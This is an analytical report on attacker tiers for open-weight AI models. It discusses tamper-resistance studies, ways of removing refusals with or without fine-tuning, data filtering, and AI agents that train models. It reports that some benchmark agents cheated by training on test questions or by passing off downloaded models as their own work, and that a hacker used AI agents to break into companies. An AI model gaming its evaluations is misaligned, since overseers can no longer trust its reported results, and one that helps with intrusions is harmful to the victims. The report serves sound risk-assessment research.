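METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The verdict on gpt-oss might therefore have depended heavily on that test. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR considered its recommendation only partially addressed. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how narrowly gpt-oss passed.

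METR pointed out that OpenAI had not asked it to consider anyone with more resources than the simulated attacker. METR's example was a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the weights for others to build on. Anyone who downloaded the start-up's model would get a version that OpenAI's study did not cover.

This is a realistic possibility. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that a version of the smaller gpt-oss model, fine-tuned for military work on 1.6 million records, performed about as well as GPT-5, a leading closed model, on new military tests. The paper shows that an outside group can assemble a far larger set of specialised material than OpenAI's 264 cyber-security challenges, though the two kinds of data are not directly comparable. It does not provide evidence of danger in biology.

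### Whether a pass covers weaker attackers

OpenAI's approach suggests that if a well-funded expert team can't make a model dangerous enough to fail the risk assessment, nobody in a lower tier can either. This is reasonable for an attacker who has less of everything. A hobbyist who removes the refusals and trains the model on public biology questions is repeating part of what OpenAI did, with less computing power and experience. OpenAI can conclude without a separate test that the hobbyist will probably get a weaker model.

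The inference holds only if the tested attacker is at least as strong as the real one in every resource that matters, so it is less secure for an attacker who is weaker overall but stronger in one resource. Suppose a ransomware gang has $50,000 for computing and a private collection of several hundred attacks that worked in past break-ins. Its budget is at most a twentieth of the simulated attacker's. But Wallace and colleagues' training data included no real-world attacks on unknown flaws, so the gang could teach the model things that OpenAI's staff could not. The pass does not show what that training would produce.

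A "weaker" attacker can mean a weaker person modifying the model or a weaker person using it. A university virologist has less money and machine-learning skill than OpenAI's team, but might get more from the retrained model than a novice would. The biology threshold concerned novices, so a model that passed could still substantially help trained biologists.

Even an attacker with fewer resources of every kind may find a method that OpenAI's team overlooked. The team concentrated on reinforcement learning, and nobody could test every alternative. Casper and colleagues point out that an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and many technical settings, and that researchers do not yet know which combinations an assessor has to try. Most people who experiment with the model will do worse than OpenAI's staff, but one unusual success could be enough.

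OpenAI would have learned much less about the lower tiers from a failure than it did from a pass. It would have needed further tests with smaller budgets to find the budget at which the danger began, and METR's request for assumptions about low-resource actors would have mattered most in that case.

A pass also applies only to the model that the developer tested. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with and without safeguards. These two families of open-weight models range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous capabilities between the two versions of a model grew with model size. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger successor to gpt-oss would pass because gpt-oss did, even against the same attacker.

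### Tests of later models

Few developers had reported similar tests by the time gpt-oss came out. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when somebody tampered with the model. The other nine developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

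In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines reported fine-tuning versions of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then testing them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The altered models provided no new uplift and remained comparable to open-weight models already available for download. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities.

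Thinking Machines says its aim, like OpenAI's, was to draw out "worst-case capabilities". But it describes only anti-refusal training, with no further training in biology or hacking, and it doesn't specify a budget for the attacker. The study therefore supports a claim about people who remove a model's refusals, including many hobbyists, but gives little evidence about a team that can also collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on training. The company argues that the release added little risk, partly on the grounds that neither model was among the most capable, and it says its approach will have to change as its models improve.

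Support for such tests has grown faster than published reports of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a required part of worst-case assessment for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also consider fine-tuning tests necessary. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. According to Casper and colleagues, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine model families whose documentation did not mention tampering tests.

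The choice of attacker may matter more as open-weight models grow. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a hobbyist can rent. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and therefore expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the risk. For those models, a test limited to a hobbyist's budget would leave out the attackers most able to retrain them.

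## How much skill and money tampering takes, 2025 to 2026

Attacker tiers are based on the assumption that only some people have the skill and money to alter a model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that removing a model's refusals takes little money or skill, even when the developer has tried to prevent it. There is much less evidence about what it takes to add dangerous capabilities.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

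*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test of how well open-weight models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. Until then, researchers had mostly tested their own defences with attacks and measures they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model with defences added by other researchers.

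Two of the nine kinds of tampering represent accidents, where someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its refusals. Six are forms of malicious fine-tuning. The last disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights.

An attack can fail because of poorly chosen settings, such as the length of the training run, so the team had software search for good ones, with 40 trials for each pairing of a model and an attack. The team scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. From each search it kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that started at 50 per cent had to stay at 45 or above. The worst case for a model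 is its highest harmfulness score across all nine attacks.

The limit on lost ability matters because some attacks destroy much of the model's knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, full fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B more compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

Even with the limit, all 21 models had a worst case above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst cases of 0.86 to 0.90. They averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, so an attacker would not have needed to know which method was best. The most effective method combined harmful training examples with the kind of prompt people use to get around refusals, and gave the highest score for 14 of the models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective.

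Larger models were no safer. In a shorter test with 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports removing the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest open-weight models, while preserving the quality of its answers.

The added defences achieved little. The best of the five was TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It lowered the worst case by 0.12, but few developers would release the defended model, which scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended one.

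Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. A carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against this attack, but every defended model they tried still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack. The stronger attack needs a longer run and more harmful examples but hardly any more expertise, so the defence separates attackers who differ only slightly.

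According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences commonly report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training examples, but the best result other teams have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. One reason for the gap, according to Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) in *One Step to the Side*, is that researchers have largely tested defences against fixed attacks that aren't adapted to the defence. A real attacker who fails can read the paper describing the defence and try something else.

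The harmfulness score is higher for answers that are specific and convincing, but an answer about growing a pathogen can be both and still be wrong. The score therefore does not measure uplift, and this limitation matters for attacker tiers.

### Tampering without training

Many defences are meant to make a model hard to fine-tune, but an attacker may not need to fine-tune it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests three small open-weight models against methods that involve no training. Some manipulate the text the model works from, and others suppress an internal signal linked to refusal. Harmful responses rose substantially, even though one model had a defence meant to make it self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning and the developers of another had built safety into its pre-training.

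Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report figures for two defences, TAR and a self-destructing one called SEAM. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, suppressing the refusal signal raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2 to 73 per cent on one set of questions and from 0 to 96 per cent on another. With TAR, the share rose less, from 5 to 26 per cent on the first set. Manipulating the text alone usually added only a few percentage points on this model, but it worked better on smaller ones.

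These figures somewhat overstate how easily a single attempt succeeds. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the attack on each question and counted a success if any variant worked. Against SEAM, a variant chosen at random succeeded only about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. When they used a separate sample of questions to pick the ten best variants, those ten achieved nearly the same result as the full set. An attacker therefore has to search for variants that work, which takes patience and a way to judge the answers. But the search takes much less computing than a training run, and one person can do it for everyone who downloads the result.

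These findings undermine a tier defined by the ability to fine-tune. An assessor might put people who can't train a model in the lowest tier and test that tier with ordinary prompts. A model with SEAM would refuse nearly everything, so the assessor would report that it is safe against low-skilled attackers. But someone in that tier who runs the model on a home computer could still get most of the refused answers without training it. For getting information a model already contains, the more important boundary is between people who can run the model themselves and people who can only use it through a company's service.

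The ability to fine-tune still matters when the attacker wants something the model doesn't know. Kuo and colleagues argue that defences have failed partly because they guard against the removal of refusals but leave harmful knowledge in the model. If the developer kept that knowledge out, the attacker would have to supply it.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Developers can filter pre-training data by removing text on a dangerous subject before the model learns from it. The attacker's task is then closer to teaching the model a new capability than to training it to stop refusing. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. It says people can undo those later defences in minutes with dozens of examples.

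In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering training data had a similar tenfold advantage over a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words), which let them remove a dangerous passage and keep the rest of the document. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

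They also report a much larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. This measures how much the model failed to learn during pre-training, not how much an attacker would have to spend. An attacker can catch up far more cheaply by fine-tuning the finished model on medical text, without repeating the pre-training.

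*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures how much training text an attacker needs to make a filtered model catch up with an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of their training text with the most medical content. For some models they also used what they call suppression, training the model at regular intervals during pre-training to predict some of the removed text worse. Acting as attackers, they then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a collection of biomedical research, until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They divided the number of tokens this took with suppression by the number it took with filtering alone.

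| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

The ratio compares two defended models. An undefended model could not serve as the baseline because it already performs at the level the attacker is aiming for and would need no further training. The ratio grew with model size, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

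Although the ratio is 20, the cost is very small. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so 2.09 million tokens on the largest model require about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second, well below the top speed of an H100, finishes in about two minutes. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about 9 cents, up from less than half a cent with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi describe the budgets as small in absolute terms. The full cost of recovery may be somewhat higher, because predicting medical text is easier than answering medical questions. Even after a longer attack, the suppressed model did worse on medical question sets than the model with filtering alone.

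An attacker can also get around filtering by giving the model documents instead of retraining it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that knew nothing about biological threats still answered questions about them when it received a textbook or paper containing the answer, but nobody had tested how well this works on complex real tasks. They also conclude that filtering protects better when developers remove an entire scientific field than when they remove a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. Filtering is awkward for cybersecurity because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

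### What a tenfold defence costs the attacker

To see whether a defence raises the tier of attacker needed to tamper with a model, an assessor has to convert the defence's cost multiplier into a dollar amount. If tampering costs $30 in computing, a defence that makes it ten or twenty times as expensive raises the cost to $300 or $600, which is still within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur at OC1. The defence would have to multiply the cost by more than 33 to exceed the OC1 limit, by more than 333 to exceed the OC2 limit of $10,000, and by more than 33,333 to exceed the OC3 limit of $1 million.

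The starting cost is realistic for simple tampering. Casper and colleagues suggest that tampering with even a model that resists thousands of training steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt that developers can yet make models resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier. The best-supported improvement in resistance is about tenfold, which is too small to move a $30 job out of the lowest tier.

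This example counts only the cost of computing and leaves out wages, failed attempts and training data, any of which could change the answer. If the attacker needed 40 trials at $30 each to find good settings, the number Hossain and colleagues used for each attack, the total would be $1,200 with no defence. A defence that made each trial cost ten times as much would raise the total to $12,000, above the OC2 limit. But an attacker who copies published settings pays for only one trial.

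Data could add even more to the cost. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the 2.09 million tokens in the largest DETER experiment come to nearly 1.6 million words, compared with 75,000 words for filtering alone. Medical articles are free, so the extra text cost the researchers nothing, and the computing cost rose by a few cents. But if the subject were so sensitive that no such text was public, and the attacker had to pay specialists 10 cents a word to write it, the same increase in text would raise the cost from $7,500 to about $157,000, which is past the OC2 limit and well into OC3.

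Attackers may not have to pay this much for data. They might repeat a small amount of text many times or have another model generate it, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for data would hinder an attacker. An assessor who reports only the computing cost leaves out the difficulty of obtaining data, which may be the most effective part of the defence.

### AI agents that train models

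Many tier systems separate attackers by skill as well as money, and assume that those in the lowest tier don't know how to train a model. An AI agent could supply that knowledge. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task using software tools, with little or no help from a person.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw pre-trained model into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small raw model, a test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It got no training data or starter code and had to decide everything itself. The study used four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, including ones on mathematics, programming and medical advice.

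In one trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a model to write short programs. It found a dataset online and wrote the training software, but its first training run hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the examples from about 200,000 to 20,000 and trained again, fixed an error in a configuration file and used its remaining time for another training run. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent. The agent's usage cost $4.62, and at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that the researchers assume for the chip, the whole job cost about $30, far less than an engineer would have charged for the day.

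The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across all the models and tests, compared with 7.5 per cent for the raw models and 51.1 per cent for the versions post-trained by their own developers. Part of the agent's gain probably came from just teaching the models to follow instructions, since the raw models reached 18.1 per cent when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. Still, the agents improved quickly. One based on a Claude model from September 2025 had scored 9.9 per cent, and one based on a November model had scored 17.1 per cent.

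Agents did best on narrow tasks with a clear right answer. On a test of writing correct commands for other software, one agent raised a Google model's score to 89 per cent, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, almost every agent's models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. An attacker wouldn't mind using a downloaded model if it did the job. Training on the test questions is a bigger problem because it produces a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure, and an unskilled attacker is the least likely to notice.

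Later work has made agents more dependable and less reliant on closed models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes software that gives an agent written guidance based on human experience of preparing data, training and evaluating models, and reports consistently better results on the same benchmark. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, an agent running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 raised one of the raw models from 4.5 to 30.0 per cent and another to 23.0. The developer's own version of the first model scored 44.8. In March, an agent running on the earlier GLM-5 had averaged 13.9 across all four models, though part of the difference is due to better software around the agent.

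With an open-weight agent, no hosting company can refuse a harmful training job or notice it afterwards. Assessors can no longer assume that someone without training skills will fail at ordinary fine-tuning of small models.

### A low-skilled hacker with capable agents

Agents can also make up for a malicious user's lack of skill. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a case that security researchers at OALABS documented in June 2026. A single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The researchers obtained a copy of the hacker's working files, which showed what the hacker had asked for and what the agents had done.

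The hacker's requests were often vague and showed little skill. The agents looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. The hacker also carelessly edited a CV that gave a full name on a hacked server used to launch the attacks. Somebody with so little skill would rank near the bottom of the STIX sophistication scale, but the results fitted a higher tier, because writing one's own tools for known flaws is the mark of an "advanced" attacker.

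Both models were closed and had their safeguards on, but this made little difference. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker claimed to be doing authorized security testing, and Uren notes that legitimate testing and criminal hacking look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well by running an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6 locally. That is plausible for routine break-ins, but nobody in this case tried it.

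This case is strong evidence that an unskilled attacker can run a multi-step attack on ordinary companies, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are. The hacker was discovered partly through carelessness, and there is no count of the people who tried the same thing and failed. The account also doesn't include how well the 14 companies had protected themselves. The case provides little evidence about well-defended targets and none about biology, where the agent can't do the laboratory work.

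### The thinner evidence on dangerous skills

Several independent teams have run experiments on refusals, covering many models, and their results agree closely. The evidence on capability training is indirect. Rank and colleagues measured agents adding skills, but only harmless skills and only in small models. Glarou and Jaggi measured the cost of teaching a model knowledge that its developer had withheld, but the knowledge was ordinary medicine and the target was only the level an unfiltered model would have reached. To surpass that level, an attacker needs material that the unfiltered model had not learned.

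The closest direct test is still OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, in which a well-funded team gained little beyond what it got from removing refusals and adding a web browser. That result and the weak scores of Rank and colleagues' agents on science questions suggest that it is harder to give a model dangerous expertise than to make it comply with harmful requests. They don't show how much harder, because OpenAI tested one large budget, while Rank and colleagues tested one small budget on different models and tasks.

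Tampering with a model will probably stop requiring expertise sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Agents improved models most where software could check each answer immediately, as it can when an attack is tried on a test computer. Software can't check advice on growing a virus this way, so an attacker with an agent would still need a biologist to judge the training data.

An experiment could narrow this gap without producing a dangerous model. Researchers could ask novices, engineers and agents to teach the same model a harmless but difficult laboratory subject, give each of them budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 in turn, and have specialists test the results. If the novices with agents matched the engineers at every budget, there would be little reason to base the boundary between tiers on training skill. If nobody improved the model much without a specialist's help,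 knowledge of the subject would be the better basis.

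## Profiles with six attributes in place of one scale, 2026

Zhang's taxonomy rates each attacker on six attributes instead of assigning a single rank. It was written as a master's project at Tsinghua University in June 2026 and posted online in August. Five of the attributes have five levels and infrastructure has four, for a total of 29. An assessor chooses one level for each attribute and writes the profile as a row of codes, such as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4].

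| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical sophistication (S)**, skill with AI models | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and automated workflows around models | Expert: changes the weights directly | Pioneer: makes breakthroughs that extend what is possible |
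| **Prior domain knowledge (P)** | Uninformed: no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Educated: some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: does the work and solves problems independently | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
| **Organizational capacity (C)** | Siloed: one person, or two to four who share every job | Group: about 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | Specialized: 12 to 30 people, defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100 people, central command | Institutional: 100 people or more, formal knowledge management |
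| **Operational infrastructure (I)** | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large-scale, sustained facilities | None |
| **Financial capacity (F)** | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
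| **Time horizon (T)** | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: a day to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

Zhang adapted the first four attributes from existing theories. The AI skill levels follow the pattern of the STIX scale, and the knowledge levels combine research on tacit knowledge with a model of how people acquire skills. The organizational levels come mainly from Joshua Kilberg's study of 254 cases of terrorist organization between 1970 and 2007. Each level adds one feature to the level below it, in the order leadership, defined roles, central command and a memory that outlasts individual members. The steps for infrastructure are access, control and scale. Someone who works in a university laboratory is at I2 because the university can withdraw access, while a group with its own laboratory is at I3.

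Two of the resources missing from RAND's scale, machine-learning skill and knowledge of the harmful domain, now have their own rows. Computing power falls partly under infrastructure and partly under money. Training data has no row, although Zhang lists freely downloadable datasets among the resources at I1. A ransomware gang's private collection of successful attacks, for example, has no obvious place in the matrix.

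### Money levels and the cost of real plots

For money, Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers had spent and then checked the boundaries against current prices. The main source is *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015), in which Oftedal used court documents and media reports to estimate the cost of plots by 40 cells in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Seven plots cost less than $1,000, 20 cost between $1,000 and $10,000, five cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and three cost more than $20,000. Three others ended before the plotters had spent anything, and Oftedal could not estimate the cost of the last two.

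These records reasonably support the $1,000 boundary. The cheapest attacks used knives or other simple weapons, and Zhang puts the cost of the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms at no more than about $75. The records support the $50,000 boundary less well. Most of the F2 plots cost under $10,000, and Oftedal's summary has a single open-ended band above $20,000, so it cannot show a gap at $50,000.

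Zhang relies on individual cases above that boundary. The September 11 attacks, which cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, fall near the top of F3. The example for F4 is the Conti group's ransomware operations. F5 is based largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. Zhang calls this top level a preliminary attempt, because such operations are rare and their finances are hard to reconstruct. F5 also has no upper limit, so it includes both Aum and an attacker with RAND's OC5 budget of $1 billion, more than fourteen times what Aum spent.

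Past spending is an imperfect guide to financial capacity, which Zhang defines as the capital available to an attacker. Oftedal's figures leave out living costs, and many cells used training camps that larger organizations had paid for. In almost a third of the cases, the cell or its members showed signs of being short of money, so those cells may have spent nearly all they had. For the others, the cost of the plot gives only a minimum for the capital available.

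Ordinary bombings may also be a poor guide to the budgets of people who want unconventional weapons. Oftedal describes a plotter who estimated in 2004 that a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would cost £70,000 (about $128,000 at the time). That is an F3 budget, well above the cost of nearly all the other plots. An assessor of biological risk who treated F2 as the normal case because most terrorists spend so little would be generalizing from people who mostly attempted something much easier.

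### Time levels and two kinds of record

The time levels draw on separate records for physical attacks and cyberattacks. For physical attacks, Zhang used *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021), which studied US federal court cases from 1980 to 2016 and could date the preparations for 272 incidents. The table shows how long the planning took, first for all incidents and then for those with the most sophisticated weapons, a category that includes biological weapons and aircraft.

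| Length of planning | All incidents (per cent) | Most sophisticated weapons (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 days | 26.0 | 6.0 |
| 21 to 95 days | 26.0 | 21.6 |
| 96 to 285 days | 23.8 | 31.3 |
| 286 days or more | 24.2 | 41.0 |

Zhang misreports some of these records. The taxonomy is wrong about the middle half of the planning times, which Zhang gives as 20 to about 95 days but which is about 20 to 285 days in Smith and colleagues' figures. Zhang also writes that about 5 per cent of cases involved less than a day of planning and that one in five took ten days or less, but in the original both figures are shares of preparatory acts. If a plotter buys chemicals nine months before an attack, tests a device three months before it, and inspects the target on the day, one of the three acts falls on the last day even though the planning took nine months.

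The error makes short plots look more common than they were. Six months falls inside the band from 96 to 285 days, so between 24 and 48 per cent of all the incidents belong in T5. For the most sophisticated weapons, the share in T5 is between 41 and 72 per cent. An assessor imitating a typical planner of a biological attack should probably assume a plot lasting at least several months. These figures cover only plots that led to a federal prosecution, so they may leave out the most careful planners.

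Another reason Zhang included levels as short as a day and a week is that AI may speed up preparation. This is a sensible allowance for the future and does not depend on the misread figures.

For cyberattacks, Zhang used Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary of break-ins the Google-owned security company had investigated. Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection. The median in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but in espionage cases it was 122. According to Zhang, about 42 per cent of intruders went undetected for up to a week, 20 per cent for 8 to 30 days, 27 per cent for one to six months, and the rest for longer.

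Dwell time depends on the defender as well as the attacker. It may be short because a security team was alert or because the attacker had finished. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves to demand payment, and Mandiant found that victims learned of the break-in from the attackers in 44 per cent of ransomware cases.

Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism records cover the preparations before an attack, while dwell time starts once the intruder is inside. Investigators can often reconstruct a bomber's purchases from receipts and witnesses, but a hacker's preparations may leave no trace. Zhang therefore treats both sources as rough proxies.

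The difference can still change a rating. If a group spends three months building its tools and ten days inside a company's network, Mandiant's measure covers only the ten days, which is T3. Zhang's own definition of time horizon includes preparation, which makes the group T4. Retraining a model is also preparation, so the phase that Mandiant's measure leaves out is the most important one for open-weight models.

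### A graduate researcher and a criminal group

Zhang works through two examples. The first is a radicalized graduate researcher, [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], who has advanced training in microbiology and works alone in a shared university laboratory. The researcher has little money but has been pursuing the plan for several months.

This person would learn little from a model that explains basic microbiology. Zhang suggests that help with planning and logistics is the greater danger, and recommends testing whether the model can plan a long task, with doctoral or postdoctoral scientists as participants instead of second-year undergraduates. Assessors could also give participants the results of steps the attacker already knows how to do. For example, a version of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial for this attacker could start with cells already grown, so that every participant could attempt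 the virus task.

The researcher is coded S2, but Zhang describes someone with minimal experience of AI beyond "basic consumer interfaces", which is almost exactly the definition of S1. People at S2 can also run a model themselves. For open weights, the step from S1 to S2 may be the most important on the scale, so the assessor needs to know whether the researcher can run a model.

Zhang's second example is a criminal group of five with the profile [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. The members want money quickly and have an informal leader. They have between $50,000 and $1 million, use commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure, and know little about their target. Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets people carry out attacks that would normally take more expertise. The test should have a deadline but run over several connected sessions, because a group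 can divide the work and carry on from one session to the next.

Two of this group's ratings are also doubtful. Zhang describes the members' fluency with AI as "intermediate", which is the name of S2. Their rented infrastructure doesn't fit I3, which Zhang reserves for attackers who own and control what they use. Commercially available computing belongs at I1, and restricted resources that belong to somebody else are at I2.

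Even with these corrections, the examples show that the taxonomy can distinguish two attackers who would both count as "moderately capable" under many company policies. An assessor with only that phrase might recruit the same participants and set the same tasks for both, and would probably learn little about either.

### How many attackers need a test

The matrix has five levels for five of the attributes and four for the sixth, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 profiles. Some are implausible, such as an institution of more than 100 people with less than $1,000, but many thousands remain.

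One profile is at least as strong as another if its level is equal or higher on every attribute. On a single scale, one attacker in any pair is always at least as strong as the other. Neither of Zhang's two examples is at least as strong as the other, because the graduate researcher has more knowledge and time, while the criminal group rates higher on the other four attributes.

Replacing a single scale with profiles can increase the number of tests a developer needs. If raising one attribute while the others stay the same never lowers the risk, a model that passes the test for one attacker should also pass for any attacker who is no stronger on any attribute. On a single scale, the developer therefore needs to test only for the strongest attacker of concern, but with profiles it needs a separate test for each profile on its list that no other listed profile matches or exceeds on every attribute.

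A pass against the graduate researcher, as Zhang rates them, covers 2 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 4 = 48 profiles, including the researcher's own. Each factor is the number of levels at or below the researcher's on one attribute. A pass against the criminal group covers 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 profiles. Sixteen profiles are in both sets, so the two passes together cover 48 + 216 − 16 = 248 profiles, or about 2 per cent of the matrix.

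A developer could instead invent a composite attacker who has the higher of the two levels on every attribute, [S3, P3, C2, I3, F3, T4]. A pass against the composite covers 648 profiles, including both of the original ones. A failure would be much less informative, because the composite is stronger than either attacker on the list, and the model might be safe against both. The developer would then have to run the two original tests as well, so the composite test saves work only if the model is likely to pass.

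A longer list can require far more tests. If two different profiles have levels that add up to the same total, each is lower than the other on at least one attribute, so neither is at least as strong as the other. There are 1,431 profiles whose levels add up to 17, and a developer who worried about all of them would need 1,431 tests, the most that any list could require.

A single test that assumes an attacker at the top of every attribute would, in principle, cover the entire matrix, but few developers could assemble the team to run it. That attacker would be an institution with over $10 million, large facilities, more than six months, and people who lead the world in both AI and the dangerous field. If the model failed the test, developers would still not know how it would fare against weaker attackers.

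All these counts depend on the assumption that more resources never reduce the risk. This is reasonable if risk means what an attacker could achieve with the model, since an attacker can leave spare money or time unused. The assumption often fails if risk means uplift, because experts may gain less from a model than novices do.

More resources may also make an attacker easier to catch. Among Oftedal's 40 cells, 53 per cent of those that paid for everything themselves carried out their plans, compared with 21 per cent of those that received outside support. Supported cells may have attempted harder attacks, so the outside money may not have caused their failures. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a larger organization is more dangerous.

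### OC2 and the gpt-oss attacker in the matrix

An assessor can try to translate RAND's and OpenAI's attacker descriptions into Zhang's attributes, which neither organization used. The table shows an attempt for OC2 and for the attacker OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss.

| Attribute | RAND's OC2 | OpenAI's gpt-oss attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | **Blank** (RAND describes security skill, not AI skill) | S4 |
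| Prior domain knowledge | P3 or P4 for cyberattacks; **blank** for biology and chemistry | **Blank** (able to collect data in the dangerous field) |
| Organizational capacity | C1 (one person) | **Blank** |
| Operational infrastructure | Probably I1 (personal equipment) | I3 if the attacker owns the training infrastructure, otherwise I2 |
| Financial capacity | F2 (up to $10,000) | F4 (seven figures for computing) |
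| Time horizon | T3 or T4 (several weeks) | **Blank** |

OpenAI's description fits 250 profiles because it allows two levels of infrastructure and leaves knowledge, organization and time unspecified. It could describe one engineer working for a week or an institution of 150 people working for a year. Wallace and colleagues needed expertise for some of their datasets, which makes P1 unlikely but does not determine the rating.

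The same missing details make it hard to tell whether OpenAI's tests cover an OC2 attacker. The gpt-oss attacker has more money and at least as much infrastructure, and no organization can rank below C1. But an OC2 hacker with strong security knowledge and six weeks to work might know more or have more time. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing how long its staff worked and which specialists took part.

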